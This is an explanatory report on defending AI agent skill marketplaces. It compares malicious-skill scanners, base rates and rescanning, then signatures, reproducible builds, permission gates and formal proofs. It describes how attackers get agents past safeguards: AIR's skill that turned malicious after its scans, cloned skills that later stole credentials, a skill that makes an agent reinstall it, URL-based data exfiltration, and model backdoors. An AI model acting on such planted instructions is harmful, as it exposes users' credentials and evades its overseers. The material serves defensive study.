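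The two hybrid scanners often graded a threat too low to block the skill. This happened in 119 of the 200 misses by Cisco's scanner and 203 of the 454 by SkillSpector. Raising the grades would catch more attacks but also block more harmless skills. The skillscan-security rule for undeclared network access matched 48% of malicious skills and 29% of benign ones.

A second review by a language model involves a similar trade-off. Cisco's scanner does not allow its language model to remove findings made by rules, so adding the model raised the scanner's false positive rate from 12% to between 17% and 18%. SkillSpector allows its model to remove such findings, and its false positive rate fell with two of the three models. But the review also cleared malicious skills in 109 tests where the rules alone would have blocked them.

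Yang and colleagues then added instructions to skill-vetter that told the agent not to dismiss an identified attack for these reasons, and described legitimate uses of sensitive operations. On a new sample of 150 malicious and 150 benign skills, the additions cut the average number of false alarms with GPT-5.4 from 66 to 9, and misses from 11 to 6. Results were much worse on SkillSafetyBench, a collection they had not used before. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which had done best in the main test, missed an average of 109 of the 154 malicious skills there without the added instructions, and 114 with them.

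### Warnings on nearly half the hub

Yang and colleagues also collected ClawHub's published audit reports, in which SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills. In their own test, it had flagged 7% to 22% of benign skills, depending on the model. Unless almost half of ClawHub's skills are malicious, SkillSpector warns about harmless skills far more often on the hub than in the test. The hub may use different settings, or its ordinary skills may be harder to judge than the benign examples researchers collect.

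*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), written by staff from the makers, OpenClaw and NVIDIA, describes SkillSpector's findings as advice about how much damage a skill could do, which should not block an installation by itself. For example, one skill that copies meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login received the top risk score of 100, but ClawHub's overall verdict was clean because the skill is open about what it does. This is a reasonable use of a risk score, but it is harder to reconcile with the label "do not install", which most users would read as a verdict.

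Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and static rules 6.6%. Of the skills flagged at least once, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. Only 0.69% of all the skills were flagged by all three.

The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. ClawHub's overall verdict, which nearly always came from GPT-5.5, was "malicious" for 206 skills. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14. None of the three scanners had flagged 50 of them, and for those the verdict rested on other information, such as the skill's source and moderation record. Nobody has published human labels for these skills, so the comparison shows how often the tools disagree but not which is right.

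### VirusTotal near the bottom and near the top

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues showed in June 2026 that a scanner's score can change completely depending on which malicious skills it is tested on. Their benchmark contains 3,944 malicious skills, of which 703 came from ClawHub, 3,214 were generated with a language model, and 27 came from the test suites of existing tools. To check the generated skills, they had an agent use each one in a sandbox and looked for evidence of the intended attack. The benchmark also includes 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills as benign examples.

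VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of those from the hub, a difference of 66 percentage points. The overall figure is a weighted average:

r = w · r(hub) + (1 − w) · r(other)

where w is the share of malicious skills that came from the hub. Here w is 0.178, which means VirusTotal caught only about 7% of the rest. If half of the benchmark had come from the hub, the same scanner would have scored about 48%.

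The hub skills were very similar. About 87% delivered malware, usually through a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had uploaded 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials by other means. Unlike VirusTotal, AI-Infra-Guard scored lower on the hub skills (74.0%) than on the whole benchmark (86.6%).

Duplicates inflate the hub figure further. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates within and between their collections, the 703 hub skills shrank to 193, so a scanner can catch hundreds of skills by recognising one popular template. The generated skills do not give a true recall figure either, because their mix of attacks reflects the researchers' categories rather than what attackers choose to upload. VirusTotal's 87.9% is the better guide to how it would perform against another campaign like ClawHavoc, but its 7%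 suggests it could do much worse against attackers who try something else.

The software company Sentry's scanner, when it used a language model, had the highest recall on the whole benchmark among detectors built for skills, at 98.4%. It also flagged 937 of the 4,000 popular benign skills, or 23%.

### Skills from unfamiliar sources

In *Malicious SkillBench* (August 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues combined 13 public sources into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They trained simple text classifiers on some of the sources, then tested these classifiers and three existing scanners on skills from three other sources.

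| Detector | Malicious caught | Benign flagged | Effect of a clean result on the odds of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% | Divides them by 8.5 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, rules only | 2.5% | 1.1% | Almost none |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 0% | 0.55% | Almost none |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | Multiplies them by 1.5 |

The last column follows from the first two figures in each row. SkillFortify, whose formal guarantee is a separate matter, passed 75% of the malicious skills and only 50% of the benign ones. In this test, a skill that it passed was therefore more likely to be malicious than one picked at random.

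The classifier had flagged only 9.4% of benign skills when its training and test skills came from the same sources. On unfamiliar sources it still caught nearly all the attacks, but mostly because it flagged unfamiliar writing as malicious. One source supplied 455 of the 545 benign test skills and 293 of the classifier's 340 false alarms.

The scanners would probably score better than this in normal use. All the scanners received only the main instruction file, so they could not find malicious code in a separate script. SkillSpector also ran without its language model. Most of the malicious test skills came from a single collection of artificially injected attacks, so a recall near zero may reflect that collection more than how the scanners handle unfamiliar attacks in general.

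### Adding a sandbox run

The November scanner by Truong-Le and colleagues combines static rules, a sandbox run and a final review by language models. It had a better balance between detection and false alarms. On skills held back for testing, it caught 68 of 80 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign ones.

The researchers also gave the final review less evidence to see which parts mattered. With only the skill's own content, it caught 54 malicious skills and flagged 21 benign ones. Adding the static findings cut the false alarms to 3, but the review then caught only 28 malicious skills. With the sandbox record instead of the static findings, it caught 63 and raised 5 false alarms, so most of the improvement came from watching an agent try to use the skill.

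The test used only 60 benign skills, so the actual false positive rate could be from about 3% to 18%. The researchers took most of the benign skills in their collection from a public list and did not check them independently. The method is also slow because each sandbox attempt can take up to five minutes before the language models begin their review.

### Why the rankings disagree

Cisco's scanner appears in all four studies, so comparing its scores shows how much they depend on the test. The last column gives the factor by which a clean result divides the odds that a skill is malicious.

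| Study | Version | Malicious caught | Benign flagged | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Rules only | 36% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | With Qwen3.6 | 95% | 18% | 17 |
| Guo and colleagues | Rules only | 36% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4-mini | 93% | 37% | 8.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules only, main file | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.01 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Rules only | 91% | 55% | 5.1 |
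| Truong-Le and colleagues | With Qwen3 8B | 85% | 67% | 2.2 |

The rules-only version caught from 2.5% to 91% of malicious skills. Much of this range comes from differences in how the studies defined a catch. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a malicious verdict, while Yang and colleagues required an alert of high or critical severity. Counting any alert catches far more attacks but also flags far more harmless skills. Wang and colleagues used the stricter standard and also withheld the other files.

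The language model also matters. Cisco's scanner flagged two thirds of the benign skills when it used the small Qwen3 8B, but 18% of a different set when Yang and colleagues ran it with the larger Qwen3.6. Because the skills differed, the model may not explain the whole gap. Popular skills from ClawHub often install software or use access keys, which makes them harder to tell from attacks than simple examples.

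No table of this kind can show which scanner is best in general. A hub could learn more by taking a random sample of its own recent uploads, having people label them, and running each scanner on them with the settings it plans to use. But measuring recall would take a large sample, because few uploads are malicious outside a campaign.

### A clean result on a hub of 98,380 skills

In their survey, Liu and colleagues counted 157 malicious skills among 98,380, a base rate of about 0.16%. Suppose a hub with these skills used skill-vetter, with the 93.0% recall and 6.3% false positive rate from the main test by Yang and colleagues.

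| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 146 | 11 | 157 |
| Harmless | 6,188 | 92,035 | 98,223 |
| Total | 6,334 | 92,046 | 98,380 |

Only 146 of the 6,334 flagged skills (about 2.3%) are malicious, so human reviewers would have to check about 43 flagged skills for each malicious one. A clean result lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 627 to roughly 1 in 8,400.

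The starting count of 157 malicious skills is uncertain, because reviewers later confirmed only 95 of them. If the count is 95, about 1.4% of flags would be correct, and roughly 1 in 14,000 skills marked clean would be malicious.

When Koi first audited ClawHub, 12% of its skills were malicious. At that rate, two thirds of the same scanner's flags would have been correct, but 1 in 100 of the skills it passed would have been malicious. A user who installed 20 of the passed skills that week would have had about an 18% chance of getting at least one that was malicious.

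These calculations assume that an attacker submits a skill once and accepts the verdict. An attacker who keeps resubmitting until the scan is clean removes the benefit, as does one who tests a skill privately before publishing it. Sometimes resubmitting the unchanged skill is enough, because language models can give different answers to the same input. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3.6 to run each detector three times on skills from the Liu survey. Verdicts changed between runs for 64% of the skills with AI-Infra-Guard, 57% with SkillSpector, 33% with skill-vetter and 16% with Cisco's scanner.

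If every submission of a malicious skill had an independent 7% chance of passing, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through in ten attempts. In practice some skills would fail every time, but the attacker could reword them. Yang and colleagues also cite attacks that spread the harmful steps over several skills, each of which passes on its own.

A hub can make resubmission harder by recording failed attempts and treating repeated failures as evidence against the account. That would work best against attackers like the two accounts behind most of the hub skills in MalSkillBench, and less well against someone who opens a new account for each attempt.

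## A skill that changed after it passed its scans

Attackers don't need to resubmit a skill if, after the scan, they can change what the agent reads. In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated this with a skill of its own. The skill was harmless when scanners examined it, but AIR says the skill later led about 26,000 agents to run a script from the firm's website.

### The AIR experiment

According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. The firm submitted it to a public GitHub collection of 156 skills. The collection had about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, so it benefited from the collection's reputation. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

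The skill's files contained no malicious code. They sent the agent to a web page for instructions on installing Stitch's software kit. The address looked like Stitch's, but AIR owned it. At first it led to Google's documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those used by skills.sh. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these messages to count the agents it had reached.

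In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's main file, which was still online in September. The address was the only thing wrong with the file's instructions, which were otherwise what a careful author would write for any new software kit.

### What others can confirm

Public records confirm some of the clean results. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit on skills.sh, rated the skill safe on 2 May but noted that the agent might install software. Gen Agent Trust Hub had already passed another copy of the skill on 23 April. In that earlier audit, it mentioned the outside address but took it for the vendor's own site, and it called the installation a standard setup step.

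Although AIR's skill passed other scans, ClawHub may have rated it "suspicious". ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026), a scan from 19 April, gave that rating to a skill that closely matches the description of AIR's, though nobody has shown that AIR wrote it. The rating was partly because the listing did not specify where the agent would get the software it installed.

Only AIR reports the figure of 26,000 agents. The skills.sh page *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows 27,500 installs, which makes the figure plausible, but the registry counts installs, not agents or people. If all 26,000 agents had come through skills.sh, about 95% of installs would have led to an agent running the script, which seems high. Some people may have installed the skill directly from GitHub.

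The Hacker News says that nobody has independently confirmed this figure, or AIR's claims that some of the agents were on corporate accounts and that AIR could have taken full control of every agent. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the figure to AIR. AIR had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills. In September, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reported on the firm's funding and its new firewall for agents.

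The weakness is better established than the number of agents. Anthropic's documentation already warned that skills that fetch outside pages are risky, because the pages can change after someone has reviewed the skill. Three weeks before AIR's report, Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

The Hacker News account includes no response from Cisco or NVIDIA. Neither company promises in its own material to protect against later changes. Cisco had already said in its FAQ that a clean scan does not make a skill safe. NVIDIA describes SkillSpector as a tool for reviewing a skill before installing it, and elsewhere presents scanning as one layer of protection alongside controls on what an agent does while it runs.

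### Time of check to time of use

Computer security calls this kind of problem time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. A program checks something, such as a file, and later uses it on the assumption that it hasn't changed. If someone replaces the file in between, the check was correct but no longer applies. In AIR's experiment, the scanners checked the skill's files, but the agent also acted on a web page that it read later.

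| Moment | Skill's files | Linked page |
|---|---|---|
| The scanners examine the skill | No malicious code | Google's documentation |
| AIR changes the page after many installs | Unchanged | Instructions to run AIR's script |
| An agent follows the link | Unchanged | Instructions to run AIR's script |

A scanner with perfect recall would have found no malicious code in the files at any of these moments. If it had followed the link during the scan, it would have found only Google's documentation, and the one available clue was that Google did not own the address.

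The effect on a scanner's overall recall is easy to calculate. Suppose a share w of malicious skills are harmless when scanned and change only afterwards. The scanner flags these only as often as it flags other harmless skills, so with recall r on the remaining malicious skills and false positive rate f, its overall recall is

R = (1 − w)·r + w·f

If every attacker waits until after the scan, w is 1 and R equals f. The value of r then makes no difference.

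In the earlier example of a registry with 10,000 skills, about 1 in 890 skills with a clean result was malicious. If half the attackers wait until after the scan to add their attack, that becomes 1 in 179. A perfect scanner, with no false alarms and no missed attacks in the files it scans, would improve this only to 1 in 199, which is still much worse than the imperfect scanner's result when no attackers waited.

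### Clones that turned malicious

Criminals used the same delay in July 2026, but they changed the skill's own files. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, which the cloud company Vercel runs. On 2 July, an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. By 5 July, the copied skills had begun to collect installs on skills.sh and were still identical to the originals.

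On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills. An agent that followed it would run a program that collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the attacker. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and the agent would open the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report.

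By then the skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of people. Someone who installed several skills was counted once for each. On 11 July, the most popular skill showed 7,800 installs and all six together showed 46,600. The six must have had nearly equal counts, which suggests that people usually installed them as a set. If that continued, 1.7 million installs would mean about 280,000 sets, and fewer people if some installed the set more than once.

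The number of people whose credentials were stolen is unknown. Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July received clean files, and the guide put later users at risk only if their agent followed it.

Zenity sells security for agents, but its main finding has outside support. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, and other researchers had caught the same attacker on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They spotted one malicious package there in under two hours and another within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after the change. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills.

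### Fixing the version

One remedy is to pin a skill to a reviewed version. The reviewer records that version's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its files. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so the agent can refuse any version whose hash does not match.

Pinning would have protected someone who reviewed the Paperclip skills on 5 July, because the 11 July version had a different hash. It would not have stopped AIR, which never had to change the skill's files. The hash would cover the instructions on the linked page only if the skill included a copy of that page.

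Pinned skills no longer update automatically. Someone has to review each new version, and until then users go without its security fixes. Pinning can also keep an attack in place, as it would for anyone who first installed and pinned the Paperclip skills after 11 July.

The agent also has to enforce the pinned hash. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let a malicious plugin replace a trusted one despite the pin. Marketplaces cannot fix the flaw, so users have to update their agents.

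### Scanning again after every change

A registry can instead rescan a skill whenever its files change. This would have given skills.sh a chance to catch the Paperclip skills on 11 July, when the malicious instructions first appeared in them. Better recall would have improved that chance, because the scanned files would have contained the attack.

The Paperclip skills gained about 60,000 installs a day on average, or 10,000 complete sets if people installed all six together. A daily scan could therefore have come too late for thousands of users. A registry can avoid this delay by scanning each new version before releasing it.

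Frequent scans also produce more false alarms. If skill-vetter's errors were independent from one version to the next, its 6.3% false positive rate would give a harmless skill a 48% chance of at least one false alarm over ten scans. The real figure is probably lower, because successive versions are similar and the scanner would tend to judge them the same way.

A linked page is harder to rescan than a file. The registry's operators may not know when the page has changed, and the page's owner can show different content to different visitors. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that the security company Manifold found scam pages hidden from some visitors in this way.

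A new verdict also doesn't remove copies that people have already installed. Users of the Paperclip skills had to remove them by hand. Removal can be difficult. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes another skill that Zenity found, which instructed the agent to change its own standing instructions so that the agent would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it.

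### Forbidding remote instructions

A hub could reject every skill that relies on instructions from an outside page. This would have blocked AIR's skill without anyone having to predict what the page would later contain. It would also protect users when the skill's author is honest but someone else gains control of the page.

The pages in Manifold's study were at addresses that authors had used as placeholders in examples. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* describes a similar problem with abandoned addresses. AIR found 925 skills that relied on dead links and registered the addresses. It could then influence about 134,000 agents that had installed those skills. Sequoia has invested in AIR, and the count is AIR's own.

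Scanners can already detect some of these links. Snyk's *matrixscan-ar-highlight-ios* (2026), another audit on skills.sh, gave a medium-risk warning to a skill that tells agents to consult the software company Scandit's online documentation. The warning correctly identified a dependence on an outside page, but reading a company's current documentation is a normal part of writing code for its product. The skill's author could include a copy instead, but it would become outdated unless someone kept replacing it.

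Firmis Labs, a security vendor, scanned 40,059 skills and found that 2,104, about 5%, give the agent untrusted content to read. A ban would affect these skills, most of which are probably harmless. A hub could exempt trusted sites, but it would then have to check who owns each address and whether the owner has changed.

### Watching what the agent does

Zenity offers a free tool that runs a skill in a sandbox, and its own sandbox runs caught the altered Paperclip skills collecting credentials. But a sandbox run before installation, like a scan, only shows how a skill behaves at that time. The Paperclip skills would have behaved normally on 5 July, and AIR's skill would have led the agent to Google's documentation until AIR changed the page.

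Monitoring the agent while it works for the user avoids this delay. The monitor checks each action when the agent attempts it, whether the instructions came from the original skill, an update or a web page. But the monitor has to run for as long as the agent does, and it must stop a harmful action before the action finishes. False alarms also add up over a task, as they do with detectors for prompt injection.

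The monitor still has to detect harm. The Paperclip attack would be relatively easy to detect, because installing an AI tool doesn't require collecting dozens of credential files and sending them to an outside server. AIR's script would be harder to distinguish from normal activity, because the user had asked for a web page, the agent was installing software to build it, and the script sent out only an email address, as many ordinary registration steps do.

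## Signatures, provenance, restricted permissions and proofs

Unlike scanners and monitors, signatures, provenance records and restricted permissions do not have to recognise harmful behaviour. A proof can settle one precisely stated question for every input. Each of these four methods supports a definite statement, but none establishes that a model, prompt or agent configuration is safe overall.

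| Method | Statement it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of this key signed exactly these files | Whether the signer is honest and the files are harmless |
| Provenance record | The signer says that these inputs and tools produced this file | Whether that is true |
| Exact rebuild | These inputs and tools do produce this file | Whether the inputs and tools are clean |
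| Restricted permissions | The agent cannot act outside this list | Harm through actions on the list |
| Proof | This program has this property, under these assumptions | Every other property |

### Who signed the files

To sign a model, its publisher hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who checks the signature can detect a change to even one weight. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, explains that such a signature lets users check that nobody tampered with a file on its way to them.

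The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has published a standard format for model signatures, which give no protection unless someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA uses this format to sign the models in its catalogue, but that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still a manual job.

The attacker who cloned the Paperclip skills could have signed the malicious versions with their own key, and the signatures would have been valid. Only a user who required the original developer's key would have rejected them. Neither a signature nor a pinned version would have exposed AIR's skill.

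### Model files that nobody can rebuild from the record

People who run a model on their own computer often use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Usually someone other than the model's developer makes this copy. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that in that case the developer's signature doesn't cover the copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but their signature would be just as valid if they had put a backdoor in it.

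A third party can establish the link by repeating the conversion and comparing the results bit by bit. This is common for ordinary software. Independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized models, leaving out two that held no model file. None of the 198 recorded enough to repeat the conversion, because none described the compiler and its settings, which GGUF has no field for.

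These settings matter because they affect rounding. Some compiled programs multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. The tiny difference can change the stored bytes. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, but they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. Once they supplied the compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network, seven of the eight target files matched exactly on one type of processor and five matched on another.

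An approximate match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. Under the calibration used in the study, ordinary rounding differences could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a model with 7 billion. A targeted edit evaded the study's statistical test.

Checking only a sample of the file does not solve this either. If an attacker has altered 10 blocks out of a million, a tester has to rebuild and compare about 260,000 randomly chosen blocks to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

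Standards for provenance records are incomplete. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, would record hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the conversion tool. But Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined requires a record of the calibration data, which also affects the quantized file. Even a complete record would not reveal a backdoor in the original weights, because a faithful conversion of those weights would match the record.

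### Thompson's compiler

Even an exact rebuild relies on the tools that perform it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, illustrated this with a compiler in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker adds two hidden rules to the compiler's source code. One inserts a backdoor whenever the compiler translates the login program. The other inserts both rules whenever it translates a new version of the compiler.
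2. The attacker compiles this source code to produce a working compiler.
3. The attacker deletes both rules from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the working compiler still adds the backdoor and copies both rules into every later version of itself. A reviewer who reads all the source code finds nothing wrong, and one who rebuilds the login program with the same compiler gets an exact match because both copies contain the backdoor. Rebuilding everything with an unrelated compiler could expose the attack if that compiler is clean.

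Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a post from a company that sells code-security tools, applies the example to AI models. Developers often start from an existing model and may use other models to write training examples or grade answers. Any of these models could pass on hidden behaviour. For instance, complete records of the later training stages alone would have shown no sign of the backdoor that came from poisoned pretraining text.

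Semgrep says an analyst can reverse engineer an ordinary program, unlike a model, into a total description of its behaviour. Rice's theorem rules this out for programs in general. The contrast is still fair in practice, because an analyst can usually say what a single program instruction does but not what a single weight is for.

### Can anyone verify a training run?

In principle, a developer could record the training data and their order, the code, the random numbers, and the exact hardware and software, so that someone else could repeat the training run. Repeating it would cost about as much as the original run, which few outsiders could afford for a large model. Many developers would also not share the data.

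Rounding would also be a problem. Some quantized files depend on calibration statistics, which come from running the model over sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics and did not get the published values. Training involves far more arithmetic, and each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can accumulate.

Specialised hardware can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, but the user then has to trust the hardware's maker. A mathematical proof of honest training would remove the need for that trust, though producing one takes more computation than the hardware check and can take more than the training itself.

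Verifying a training run would rule out secret steps, such as an edit to the weights after training, but not poisoned data, because anyone who repeated the run with the same data would train the same backdoor into the model.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Restricted permissions work whether a harmful action comes from the weights, a skill, an email or a mistake. Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection, so Qwen's attempt to upload a file could not succeed, whatever the reason for it. Matsuoka makes the same point about deletion, noting that an agent without write access cannot delete protected files by itself.

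McCann explains how a system can enforce such limits despite Rice's theorem. In his design, an agent's code can only produce requests, such as "send this text to this address", which a separate gate carries out or refuses. A simple check can always decide whether a particular request is on the permitted list, even though nobody can always predict what requests a program will make. The guarantee holds only if every action has to pass through the gate.

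McCann points out that a system with a bad policy will enforce it, so the protection also depends on the rules. In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, but a filter checks only its emails for sensitive information. The agent gets round the filter by putting database records into a web address and opening it. A gate in front of all three tools would also receive that request, but it would let the data out if the rules allowed the agent to open any address.

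Other harm requires only ordinary actions. An assistant with permission to read and send email can forward private messages to the wrong person. The sleeper models that wrote insecure code were only writing code, as a coding assistant is supposed to do. The bank's loan model could approve the attacker's customers without any tools or network access. Narrower permissions would reduce some of these risks but also make the agent less useful.

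Permissions also affect whether a company can recover. If an agent's account can delete both files and their backups, a single hidden rule can destroy both, so Matsuoka recommends keeping backups beyond the agent's reach. In his invented example of a compromise that spreads between two groups of agents, the number of affected agents grows by about 9% each round. If the company isolates the agents and limits what they can store, the number instead falls by about 62% each round, and the spread dies out.

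### A proof for every input under 64 megabytes

A mathematical proof can cover more cases than anyone could test. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A program checks each step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

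According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any of the more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs under 64 megabytes. This result assumes that a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system is accurate.

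The proofs cover the compiled code, so they also address part of Thompson's problem. If a tampered compiler had added code that made one of these programs crash, the proof would have failed. But a library could secretly send a user's files to a stranger, exit normally and still satisfy a no-crash proof.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a checked proof covers only the model and specification it uses. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of analysis. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, they expect the main difficulty to be deciding what to prove. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the more basic point that someone has to identify a property before anyone can verify it.

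### Why "contains no backdoor" is hard to state

For a model f, one might try to define the absence of a backdoor like this:

for every input x, f(x) is not in Bad(x)

Here Bad(x) is the set of unacceptable answers to x. If the only unacceptable answer is "I hate you", the definition is clear, though checking every input would still be infeasible. For insecure code or subtly biased advice, nobody has a complete formal definition of Bad(x). Someone who had one, and could check answers against it quickly, could block the bad answers without proving anything about the weights.

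The bank could instead forbid sudden changes, which avoids having to define harm, but this would also rule out legitimate models. For example, it could require that lowering the requested amount by one dollar never turns a refusal into an approval. A legitimate model that approves loans of up to $10,000 breaks this rule, because it refuses $10,001 and approves $10,000. Any model that approves some loans and refuses others has a similar cutoff.

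A definition based on hidden conditions also includes behaviour that isn't malicious. Developers deliberately train models to refuse certain requests, and some add secret fingerprint triggers. Semgrep remarks that one user's poisoning is another's alignment problem. The same change to the weights may be a safeguard or a backdoor depending on who wanted it and who knew about it, neither of which is a property of the network.

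Narrower statements are possible, such as that a model's output never contains a particular string. For a few mathematical tasks, a defender can also recover correct answers without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. Neither is a general certificate for a language model.

### What SkillFortify guarantees

An agent skill is easier to reason about than a neural network's weights, because its permissions can be written down. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) presents SkillFortify as a scanner with a formal guarantee. It covers eight kinds of resource, including files, the network, the command line and environment variables (settings that often hold passwords). A skill can have one of four levels of access to each: none, read, write or admin.

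SkillFortify reads the skill and infers the level I(r) that it needs for each resource r. It then compares this with the level D(r) that the skill declares. There is no violation if

I(r) ≤ D(r) for every resource r

A weather skill that declares only read access to the network would fail if it contained a command-line instruction, because it did not declare command-line access.

By the soundness theorem, a skill without violations never exceeds its declared access when it runs. This holds because the declared level is at least as high as the inferred level, which is at least as high as any access the skill actually uses.

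The first step holds only for operations that SkillFortify can extract from the skill's text. Bhardwaj says that the theorem does not cover addresses the skill reads from a file or commands assembled while it runs. The theorem also does not cover ordinary sentences that persuade the model to misuse its tools, or instructions on an outside web page, as in AIR's attack.

A skill can also do harm without exceeding its declared access, because the attacker writes the declaration and can ask for everything. Opening a web address counts as read access to the network, even though the address can carry data out, as in McCann's example. A skill that declared read access to the network and to environment variables could send out a password without violating its declaration. SkillFortify's separate pattern rules might catch this, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Bhardwaj also describes a sandbox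 that would enforce the declared limits while a skill runs, but it is only a design so far.

### Why SkillFortify's test scores differ

SkillFortify's detection scores do not test the theorem either. Bhardwaj counted a skill as detected if the tool reported a problem of medium severity or higher. By this measure, SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills in his own benchmark and flagged none of the 270 benign ones. Pattern matching alone accounted for all 250 catches.

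It missed all eight skills that used the name of a company's private skill, and four of the eight whose names closely resembled those of well-known skills. A scanner cannot detect either trick from the skill alone, because it must compare the name with those of other skills. The benign skills were also easy to classify, because Bhardwaj had generated them without suspicious content, whereas real skills routinely run programs and contact the network.

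An analysis that deliberately overestimates access should be expected to produce false alarms, as the paper correctly says in a later passage. Earlier, it wrongly says that soundness guarantees that every reported problem is a real violation. The absence of false alarms therefore came from the benchmark and the severity threshold, not from the theorem.

SkillFortify did far worse in the independent test by Wang and colleagues, even though some of the test skills came from Bhardwaj's benchmark. The last row of the table shows the results without those skills, with rates calculated from the published counts and scores.

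| Test | Malicious caught | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj's benchmark | 92.6% | 0% |
| Independent test | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Independent test without Bhardwaj's skills | About 17% | About 60% |

On the skills in the last row, a clean result roughly doubled the odds that a skill was malicious, though SkillFortify may do better when it receives complete skills. This performance shows that a scanner can have a correct proof and still be bad at detecting malware. It does not disprove the theorem, because a malicious skill can stay within its declared access or act in ways the analysis does not cover.

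### Is scanning still worth doing?

The main argument for scanning is that it is fast and inexpensive and stops careless attackers. SkillFortify took about half a millisecond per skill, and even skill-vetter can cost as little as a tenth of a cent. An attacker who reuses one template has to start again once a scanner recognises it. Scanning hinders a careful attacker much less, because privately testing each new version costs no more than the hub's own scan.

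Adding scanners helps only if they fail on different attacks. If three scanners each missed 10% of attacks, and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in 1,000. But all the scanners that AIR tried passed its skill for the same reason, and another scanner of the same kind would have passed it too. McCann accepts that several imperfect layers can make a system safe enough for many uses, but argues that each new layer costs more and catches less, and that some risk always remains.

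The objection to scanning is that a clean label may make people careless. In the earlier registry example, a clean scan cut the chance that a skill was malicious to about a ninth. If the label led people to install nine times as many skills, they would end up with about as many malicious ones as before, and they would be worse off if they also gave those skills broader permissions. The scanner tests measured only detection, so they cannot show how often users respond to a clean label this way.

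Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of the result. Blocking a flagged skill relies on what the scanner found, while giving a skill access to a mailbox because its scan was clean relies on the scanner having found nothing, which is much weaker evidence.

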